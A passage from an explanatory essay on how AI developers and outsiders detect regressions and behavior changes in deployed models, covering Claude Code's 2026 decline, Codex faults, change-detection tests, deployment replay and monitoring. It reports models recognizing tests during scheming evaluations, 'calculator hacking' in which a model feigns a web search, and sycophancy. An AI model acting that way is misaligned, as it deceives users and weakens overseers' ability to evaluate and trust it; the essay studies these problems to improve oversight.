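The third change came with the release of Opus 4.7 on April 16. The new model wrote longer responses than the old one, so Anthropic added a line to Claude Code's system prompt limiting Claude to 25 words between tool calls (actions such as opening or editing a file) and, usually, 100 words in a final answer. Anthropic had tested the line internally for weeks and found no harm. While investigating the complaints, engineers ran a broader set of evaluations and removed lines of the prompt one at a time to measure each one's effect. One evaluation showed a 3% drop with the limit in place, and Anthropic removed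 it on April 20.

A drop in one of many evaluations can occur by chance, but this one appeared with both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, which makes chance less likely. A loss of this size is easy to miss, because distinguishing a 70% success rate from a 67% one takes about 3,800 tasks per version by the formula for comparing two failure rates, although running both versions on the same tasks reduces the number. Users had little chance of identifying the cause, because the line arrived on the same day as Opus 4.7, and anyone whose results got worse that week would naturally have blamed the new model.

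The three changes affected different groups of users at different times, and together they looked like a general, inconsistent decline. Anthropic began looking into reports in early March, but at first neither its evaluations nor its staff's own use reproduced the problems. It credits users who sent feedback or posted reproducible examples. However, a commenter quoted by InfoQ (2026) notes that while a programmer working alongside Claude can see and correct a drop in quality, nobody is there to notice one in an automated job.

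Anthropic later tested whether its automated code reviewer could have caught the caching bug. It gave the reviewer the original code changes and the other code needed to understand them. The reviewer found the bug when it used Opus 4.7 but not when it used Opus 4.6. This is encouraging, but it is only one bug, which the engineers chose because they already knew about it. Anthropic doesn't report how many false alarms Opus 4.7 raises on harmless changes. Opus 4.7 also came too late for this bug, since Anthropic released it six days after the fix.

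### What one developer's logs showed

Anthropic's first responses to the complaints made its later account harder to believe. *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code's monthlong decline* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company initially implied that nothing was wrong and that users were largely to blame for any problems. Many users suspected that it was secretly saving computing power. Anthropic denies ever degrading its models on purpose, and its account of the three changes supports that denial for the models themselves. But the first change did reduce the default amount of reasoning, so users who noticed a difference were not imagining it.

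The most detailed outside evidence was a public complaint that Stella Laurenzo, a director at the chipmaker AMD, filed on April 2 (VibeCodeHQ, *An AMD Director Documented Claude Code's Quality Collapse*). It used the developer Ben Vanik's logs of 6,852 sessions and 234,760 tool calls. Vanik published the analysis as *Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows* (benvanik, 2026).

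| Measure | January 30 to February 12 | February 13 to March 7 | March 8 to 23 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Files read per edit | 6.6 | 2.8 | 2.0 |
| Edits to files Claude had not recently read | 6.2% | 24.2% | 33.7% |
| User interruptions per 1,000 tool calls | 0.9 | 1.9 | 5.9 |

These are good measures because they record what Claude did. A programmer who edits a file without reading it is likely to break something, and a user who interrupts has usually seen a mistake. These measures could have revealed a change in behavior long before anyone agreed on whether the finished code was worse.

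The analysis is much weaker as evidence of what went wrong. It covers one person's work on four projects, and Claude wrote it. Its best period contains only about 1,200 edits, compared with about 15,000 in the worst. It also counts 5,608 user prompts in February but only 1,498 requests to the model. Each prompt normally needs at least one request, so the February logs are probably incomplete. Vanik also went from running one to three sessions at a time in February to ten or more in March, across more projects, so some of the decline could reflect harder or less closely supervised work.

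The timing doesn't fit Anthropic's account very well either. Files read per edit had fallen to 2.8 by the week of February 16, more than two weeks before the first of Anthropic's three changes. In a reply to the complaint, Boris Cherny of the Claude Code team suggested that adaptive thinking might be a cause. Opus 4.6 had introduced this feature on February 9, letting the model decide how long to reason about each step. Anthropic had evaluated it and thought it generally worked better than a fixed amount of reasoning.

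Cherny later read five conversations from another user who had complained. All of them used high effort, so the default setting did not cause the errors. Cherny found that Claude had not reasoned at all on the turns where it invented facts, such as a version number, but had reasoned at length on the turns it got right. Five conversations are too few to show how common this was, but adaptive thinking may have been a fourth cause, which Anthropic's report on the three changes doesn't mention.

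Vanik's analysis instead blamed Anthropic's decision to hide Claude's reasoning from users. The hidden share rose from 1.5% on March 5 to 100% within a week, and complaints grew over the same days, which looked like strong evidence. Cherny replied that the change affected only the display. The harmful change was the lower effort setting, which had arrived a day or so earlier. Outsiders could see that the reasoning was hidden much more easily than they could measure the effect of the lower setting.

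The analysis also tested a popular theory that Claude reasons less when its servers are busy. After March 8, estimated reasoning was 17.7% lower outside working hours than during them, the opposite of what the theory predicts. The analysis still concluded that reasoning depended on server load, based on particular hours, including one with only 13 samples.

Other outside measurements are mostly inconclusive. Nolan cites the security company Veracode, which found that Opus 4.7 introduced a vulnerability in 52% of coding tasks, compared with 51% for the older Opus 4.1. This compares two models, so it is little help in identifying faults in Claude Code. The head of another security company, TrustedSec, said his team had measured a 47% drop in the quality of Claude's code, but that figure combines defects, security problems and completion rates, which makes it hard to compare with Anthropic's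 3%.

### Similar regressions at OpenAI

OpenAI had a similar experience with Codex, its competitor to Claude Code. Complaints increased after OpenAI released a new model on September 15, 2025, although its main product metrics and its employees' use showed nothing wrong. The company assigned a group of engineers to think of possible causes and test them one by one. Their report, *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025), found no single large fault.

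OpenAI did find several small problems. Some older hardware gave slightly worse results, so they removed it. When a conversation became too long, Codex replaced it with a summary, and each further summary made the results worse. In fewer than 0.25% of sessions, a bug in token selection made the model switch languages mid-sentence. Anthropic had seen much the same symptom two months earlier, from a different bug.

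Some of the reported decline may have come from changes in how people used Codex. Users were connecting more outside tools to it and running more sessions that were long enough to need summarizing. An unchanged product can therefore give worse results over time, so comparisons with last month's results are unreliable.

OpenAI also moved all its employees to the setup customers used, about five months before Anthropic's problem with staff builds. It improved its feedback command so that engineers could trace a reported conversation to the hardware that had handled it. Anthropic had lacked this link between complaints and infrastructure in August. The link covers conversations that users choose to submit.

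Even this investigation missed a fault. Fitch, an outside developer, traced a severe slowdown to a security measure that first shipped in Codex on October 1. When Codex started another program, the measure removed settings that specified where to find the software libraries the program needed. Some programs then used a much slower library instead, without producing an error. OpenAI fixed the fault on January 9, 2026, 100 days after the measure shipped and one day after Fitch reported the cause.

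OpenAI's engineers had evaluated every version of Codex from 0.40 onward, including the first faulty release, 0.43, and found that all of them performed equally well. The evaluations probably ran on machines that didn't need the missing settings. Codex would have been much slower for developers who depended on those settings, but OpenAI's measurements of response time remained normal because the delay was on the developers' computers.

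Some later problems were found faster. In February 2026, a user who thought Codex had become slower and felt different turned on its logs. The user had selected GPT-5.3-Codex, but the logs listed GPT-5.2 as the model that had answered, according to the user's post, *GPT-5.3-Codex being silently routed to GPT-5.2?* (2026). This is one person's report, but it shows how much time a single log line can save when someone needs to know which model answered.

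*GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7*, by Editor J, reports that in May 2026 OpenAI took about a day to fix two faults that had made GPT-5.5 worse in Codex over roughly 48 hours. Anthropic's repairs all took far longer, except the one for the length limit. OpenAI didn't publish what the two faults were, so other developers can't tell whether it had better checks by then or an easier problem.

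## Which checks can catch a change in an AI model's behavior?

A company that has built a product on an AI model usually wants the model to stay the same. It can use a statistical test to detect a change without defining a good response. A developer releasing an update already knows the model has changed and wants to know whether it got worse. To find out, the developer needs a standard of good behavior and a reliable way to apply it.

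### Has the model changed?

Outsiders reach a model through an endpoint, a network address where a provider offers it. They see only its responses, which vary by chance even when nothing has changed. In *Model Equality Testing*, Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) collected responses to the same 25 prompts from an endpoint and from a trusted copy of the model, then counted how often two responses had the same token in the same position. If responses from one source match each other more often than they match responses from the other source, the models probably differ.

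With ten responses per prompt and a 5% false-alarm rate, the test had a median detection rate of 77.4% for changes such as storing the model's weights less precisely to save money. In the summer of 2024, it flagged 11 of 31 endpoints offering Meta's Llama models as not matching the weights Meta had released. False alarms alone would explain only one or two.

Responses are limited evidence because they show only the tokens the software picked. Some endpoints also return log-probabilities, the logarithms of the probabilities the model gave to its most likely tokens, which show how close the other candidates came. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes a test that sends the single letter "x" and requests one token. The log-probabilities fluctuate slightly between requests, so the test averages them over several requests and measures how far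 the averages have moved since an earlier period. It then pools the old and new measurements and splits them at random many times. If the random splits rarely produce a gap as large as the real one, the model has probably changed.

One letter is enough because further training usually changes most of a model's weights. Gao and colleagues had already found that training a model on computer code changed how it continued passages from Wikipedia.

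The researchers compared three tests on 290 slightly altered copies of five models. The score in the table is the chance that a test rates an altered model as more different than an unaltered one, so guessing would score 0.5.

| What the test compares | Score | Cost of hourly sampling for a year |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on 100 algebra questions | 0.878 | $332 |
| Responses of 50 tokens (*Model Equality Testing*) | 0.670 | $146 |
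| Log-probabilities of one token | 0.915 | $0.14 |

This benchmark comes from the same team as the log-probability test, and its focus on small changes suits that method. Still, the test is so much cheaper that outsiders can afford to monitor many models. An earlier project that ran ordinary benchmarks on five models four times a day cost $5 a day and stopped after 40 days.

Chauvin and colleagues ran their test on 189 endpoints for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes. Of the four providers they contacted, two declined to share details and two didn't reply, so nobody outside those companies knows how many of the 37 were false alarms. The method works only where providers return log-probabilities, as they did for 23% of the endpoints the researchers could reach through OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many companies' models.

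### A worked example with two tied words

In *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) found a way to detect small changes from tokens alone. They look for prompts where the model's two most likely next tokens are almost exactly tied, because a tiny change in the model can then decide which one ranks first.

Suppose only tokens A and B are in contention, and A's score is higher by *d*. By the temperature formula given earlier, the probability of A is

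1 / (1 + exp(−*d*/*T*)).

In the old version, the two tokens have equal scores, so each appears half the time at any temperature above zero. An update raises token A's score by 0.05. At a temperature of 1, A's probability rises only from 50% to 51.2%, and an engineer would need about 25,000 responses from each version to detect the difference reliably. At a temperature of 0.01, A's probability rises to 99.3%.

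The engineer now sends the prompt ten times at the lower temperature and raises an alarm if only one of the tokens appears. If the model hasn't changed, all ten responses agree with probability 2 × (1/2)^10, so the false-alarm rate is 0.2%. If it has changed, all ten agree about 94% of the time. Ten responses can therefore detect a change that would otherwise take thousands, but only on a prompt with a near-tie. If A had already been ahead by 1, it would have appeared every time both before and after the update.

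Exact ties between a model's most likely next tokens should be extremely rare, but rounding and small fluctuations on the servers make them common enough to use. The researchers sent many random prompts three times each at temperature zero and kept those that produced more than one answer. They found at least one such prompt on 78% of 131 endpoints.

A separate trial monitored 53 endpoints for 23 days and found lasting changes on eight. One of these changes matched a public notice from the hosting company Together AI, which had redirected requests for one Mistral model to a larger model.

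### Where tests for change fall short

A test that sends one request an hour can easily miss a fault that affects only some requests. When Anthropic's software was sending 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests to the wrong servers, such a test would have reached one of those servers about once every five days. A test of the API would also have missed the three changes that made Claude Code worse in 2026, because they didn't affect the API.

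A provider could also recognize the test prompts and answer them with the old model. Companies that resell access to other companies' models can profit by charging for an expensive model and serving a cheap one. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) applied Gao and colleagues' test to three such resellers and found that one gave responses that differed from the real GPT-5's. It cautions that passing the test doesn't certify a reseller, because the test covers only the sampled responses. A reseller might also serve the real model for only some requests, so *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) evaluates a way to estimate the share of requests that another model answers.

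Even a perfect test for change can't show whether the change is bad. *RADE* (2026) measures change as the share of requests for which two versions choose different kinds of outcome, such as answering, declining or passing the request to a person. This identifies requests that engineers should inspect, but some of the differences will be improvements. The measure also misses a change from a good answer to a bad one, because both count as answering.

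Richter, He and colleagues (2024), in *An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models*, come closer to testing for harm by measuring one chosen behavior. They score each response for toxicity, for example, and a small neural network, starting with $1, bets on how the two versions' scores will differ. If the versions behave alike, its bets make no money on average, and its chance of ever reaching $20 is at most 5%. If they differ, its money tends to grow, and at 1% per prompt it would reach $20 after about 300 prompts. As with Netflix's sequential test, engineers can check the total at any time. They can also set a tolerance, which works like a fee on each bet, so the network can't profit from small differences.

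In one experiment, the researchers trained the safety behavior out of Meta's Llama 3 in ten stages. With up to 2,000 responses, the test detected even the least altered stages almost 80% of the time, and false alarms stayed below 5%. But the test reacts to changes in either direction, including when a model becomes less toxic, so a person still has to decide which changes are acceptable.

### Evaluations that can block a release

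A behavioral evaluation tests a model before release using a set of prompts, a rule for grading the responses and, if it serves as a release gate, a limit that the new model must meet. OpenAI had tests for deception and invented facts before April 2025, but it used them mainly to track progress. It has since promised to let behavioral faults block a launch.

The same kind of evaluation can test changes to a system prompt. After finding that a limit on reply length had made Claude Code slightly worse, Anthropic said it would run a broad set of evaluations for every change to Claude Code's system prompt. It also continues to remove lines one at a time to measure the effect of each. For changes that might make Claude less intelligent, it plans to add waiting periods and gradual rollouts.

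Testing a prompt by removing one line at a time is slow if the effects are small. By the earlier estimate, distinguishing a 70% success rate from 67% takes about 3,800 tasks per version. A 50-line prompt has 51 versions to test, including the full one, so the whole test takes about 194,000 tasks. The method can also miss lines that interact. If two lines give the same harmful instruction, removing either one leaves the other in place, so the behavior doesn't change. Testing every pair would catch this, but 50 lines make 1,225 pairs. Anthropic reports one such interaction, in which the length limit did harm in combination with other changes to the prompt.

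A provider can't anticipate every customer's needs, so *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) proposes that customers run their own checks before adopting a new version. A company that uses a model to fill in forms, for instance, could test each new version on its own forms and reject any version that makes too many mistakes. This works only if the provider keeps the old version available.

All these evaluations measure only what someone thought to test, the same weakness that let the sycophantic GPT-4o reach users. The test prompts may also look nothing like what users write.

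### Replaying real conversations

OpenAI now also tests new models on conversations that people have already had. It described an early version of this method in 2025. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, later evaluated it on releases in the GPT-5 series. It works as follows:

1. Engineers take a random sample of recent ChatGPT conversations, remove identifying details and cut each one off after a user's message.
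2. The new model writes the next response.
3. Another model grades that response for known kinds of misbehavior and looks for new ones.
4. After release, the same grader checks real conversations, so that engineers can compare their forecast with what happened.

The method doesn't expose users to the new model. It requires another model to grade hundreds of thousands of responses, but engineers don't have to write new prompts for every fault.

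OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that the typical forecast was off by a factor of 1.5. In 13 cases, a kind of misbehavior became at least 1.5 times more or less common. Replay correctly predicted the direction of the change in 12 of them, while OpenAI's older method, which used prompts that had caused trouble in the past, did so in seven.

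For GPT-5.4, Williams and colleagues also compared replay with a much simpler method, which assumed that each kind of misbehavior would stay as common as it had been with the previous model. Replay had less of an advantage over this method. It was more accurate in 11 of 20 categories, but its average score was no better. Among the 11 categories whose rates changed a lot, which matter most for a release decision, replay was more accurate in eight.

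The worst forecast was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for something. Replay predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses from GPT-5.4, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. The researchers think the main reason is that the replay software differed from the software serving users. When they removed this source of error, the worst remaining forecast was off by a factor of about 2.5. Replay would still have exposed calculator hacking before it first appeared with GPT-5.1, which is encouraging, but this is a single success with a fairly common fault.

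Replay is poor at finding rare faults. OpenAI doesn't expect it to measure anything that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. If a disastrous response occurs once in ten million conversations, a replay of a million has about a 10% chance of containing at least one. Developers still need prompts designed to provoke the most dangerous behavior.

The method also tests only one response at a time, following a conversation with an older model. Suppose a new model encourages a user's mistaken belief a little more in every reply. Replay would show the slight encouragement in the first reply but not the combined effect of 50 replies. In early experiments, simulating several turns didn't noticeably improve the forecasts, though those forecasts concerned faults that a grader can recognize in a single response. The sample also excludes business customers, users who opted out of model training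 and conversations with attached files, so replay may miss faults that occur mainly in those cases.

Sessions with AI agents are harder to replay because agents open files, run programs and send requests over the internet. Letting an unreleased model repeat those actions could cause the damage the test is meant to prevent. OpenAI instead has another model imitate the results of those actions, using the original conversation, a copy of the code and records of similar actions. A model trying to tell real sessions from simulated ones mistook the simulated session for the real one 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. When the imitating model worked without these aids, the rate was only 11.6%.

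Outsiders can try replay with public data. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) used about 100,000 WildChat conversations that people agreed to share in 2023 and 2024. Its forecasts of misbehavior rates were, on average, within roughly a factor of three of the real rates, which is useful for comparing models. But the errors were about 37 times larger for the six kinds of misbehavior most closely tied to agents, which were rare when people wrote those conversations.

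### When the grader is wrong

A model can grade far more responses than people can, but when a fault is rare, even a low error rate can produce more false flags than real ones. Suppose the model being tested misbehaves in 10 of every 100,000 responses, and the grader catches all 10 but also flags 0.1% of the good responses. It will raise about 110 flags, 100 of them false. If an update doubles the misbehavior, the total rises only to about 120, which is easy to mistake for noise. People can check the flagged responses, but each false flag gives them another response to check.

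Comparing forecasts with later results doesn't reveal this kind of error, because OpenAI uses the same grader for both. If the grader can't detect a subtle form of flattery, both the forecast and the rate measured after release will be too low. Sycophancy isn't among the 19 categories that Sheahan and Carroll list, although emotional reliance is. Replay might therefore have missed the GPT-4o fault unless its search for new misbehavior had found it.

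A grader may also favor models similar to itself. Sheahan and Carroll used an OpenAI model to rank 15 models from four companies and acknowledge that it may have favored OpenAI's models. A second grader produced almost the same ranking, but it was also an OpenAI model, so it could have the same bias.

Better models make better graders. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) compared three OpenAI models with human experts. GPT-5 found more of the real faults than the older o3 and o1, raised fewer false alarms and judged severity more accurately. However, some graders rely on the tested model's written reasoning, for instance to see whether it hid its doubts. They'll lose that evidence if future models reason less openly.

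### When the model recognizes the test

An evaluation can mislead if the model behaves better during tests than with users. OpenAI reports that models' awareness of being tested has influenced the results of behavioral evaluations. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to identify tests, it labeled at least 98.9% of the sessions from ordinary evaluations as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of replayed ones. It often relied on obvious clues, such as exam-style questions.

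A model that can recognize a test when asked doesn't necessarily behave differently during one. Statements that it was being tested appeared in GPT-5.2's reasoning in 26.8% of samples from evaluations designed to provoke scheming, compared with 0.018% of real conversations. Replay largely avoids the problem of models recognizing tests because it uses real prompts.

Counting such remarks is an imperfect measure of how often a model recognizes a test. Forkast reports that the safety company Apollo Research found them in 16% of samples from GPT-5.6 Sol, down from 43% for a version of GPT-5.5. The new model may recognize fewer tests, or it may mention them less often. According to *Igor Ivanov's Shortform*, Apollo found Claude Opus 4.6 so aware of being tested that the company could not properly assess the model's behavior.

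### Watching the live service

After release, developers can evaluate how the model behaves with real users. Sheahan describes models that search ChatGPT conversations for signs that a user is becoming upset, then look for a mistake by ChatGPT that might explain it. Conversations with such signs were about twice as likely to contain violations of OpenAI's guidelines. In one case, a user asked for a small program to delete certain data from a spreadsheet. ChatGPT misunderstood the request and didn't suggest a backup, and the user lost all the data.

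This search can find faults that nobody listed in advance, including some that users don't notice. But it would be a poor way to find sycophancy, because flattery may make users happier even when the advice is bad. Developers would also need to grade a random sample of cheerful conversations.

These checks also need a control group. Williams and colleagues found that rates of misbehavior often varied more during one model's time in service than between one model and the next. Some of this variation came from changes to the system prompt, and some probably came from changes in what people were asking. A rise in misbehavior after an update is therefore weak evidence that the update caused it, unless the rate does not also rise for people still using the old model.

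Outsiders have a harder time monitoring models for harm. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) studied nine companies that offer their own models and found that six have terms that forbid or may discourage independent benchmarking. None of the nine gave outsiders a way to verify that the model in service is the one described in its published safety tests.

### What people notice

Experts who talk to a model before release can react to things that no test measures, as OpenAI's testers did when GPT-4o felt slightly off. But there are few of them, and they have only a short time with each version. OpenAI has also promised to let volunteers try some models early. Volunteers can explain in their own words what they dislike, but they are probably keener on AI than most users. They also know that the model is new, which may make them forgive faults more easily or look harder for them.

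User reports cover situations that neither group would think of, but they work badly when the user enjoys the fault.

None of these methods is good at detecting harm that builds up over weeks. To detect such harm, a company could run a long experiment, as Google did with advertising. The company would keep a random group of users on an old version for several months, give the rest every update, and ask both groups the same questions about their well-being and reliance on the model.

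A long-term group would also reveal a gradual decline. Suppose five updates each raise the share of flattering responses by two percentage points. Each update looks nearly harmless when compared with the version before it, but the fifth shows a ten-point rise over the group still on the original version. Detecting a ten-point rise takes only about one twenty-fifth as much data as detecting a two-point rise. The company would have to keep the old model running, though, and the group would miss real improvements. If the old version turned out to be unsafe, the company would have to end the experiment early.

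### Why a rollback may not undo the harm

A check is most useful if the company can act on the result. The quickest fix for bad behavior is often to change the system prompt, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o. A new instruction can suppress the behavior, but it leaves the trained tendency in place and may have side effects, as Anthropic's length limit did.

Business customers can protect themselves with a pinned version, a dated copy of a model that the provider promises not to replace. Abraham and Bucknall found that five of the nine companies documented such versions. Providers can switch other model names to a new model at any time. DeepSeek's "deepseek-chat", for example, went through ten documented releases in 19 months. None of the seven companies that also run a chatbot disclosed which dated version the chatbot was using, so an ordinary user who suspects a change can't easily check.

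Pinning a model version doesn't stop the system that serves it from changing. For *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations*, Ristea and Mavroudis (2026) sent identical requests to OpenAI models for two months and recorded the configuration code returned with each response. Four of the models were pinned versions, and each returned between 37 and 163 different codes. A new code may reflect only different hardware or software, so this doesn't show that the answers got worse. Chauvin and colleagues had found no change in the log-probabilities of one of those four models during 2025. But a pinned version wouldn't have protected customers from Anthropic's routing error, which sent requests to the wrong servers without changing the model.

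Pinned versions also expire. Anthropic retired Claude 3 Haiku from its own service in April 2026, while Amazon's service listed it until September. A customer who stays on an old version until it is retired keeps its faults and then has to accept several updates at once.

Some users may not want the fault removed. In the four-week experiment by Kirk and colleagues, people became sadder about ending conversations with a model. Someone attached to a model may experience its replacement as a loss, even if the new one is safer. Sheahan's graders found that GPT-5 made fewer untrue statements than GPT-4o but had a less casual tone, and some users criticized it as less warm. A company can ease the change by keeping the old model available for a while, but the people most attached to it will then probably keep using it.

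Finally, a rollback restores the model but doesn't undo what it has already done. It doesn't recover the deleted spreadsheet data or give a job back to someone who quit on a flattering model's advice. The old responses also remain in users' conversations as context for the restored model. ChatGPT can also draw on memories of earlier conversations, and OpenAI has seen cases in which memory made sycophancy worse. If the company later trains a model on ratings collected while the faulty version was in use, some of the fault could return in a model that never had the original update.
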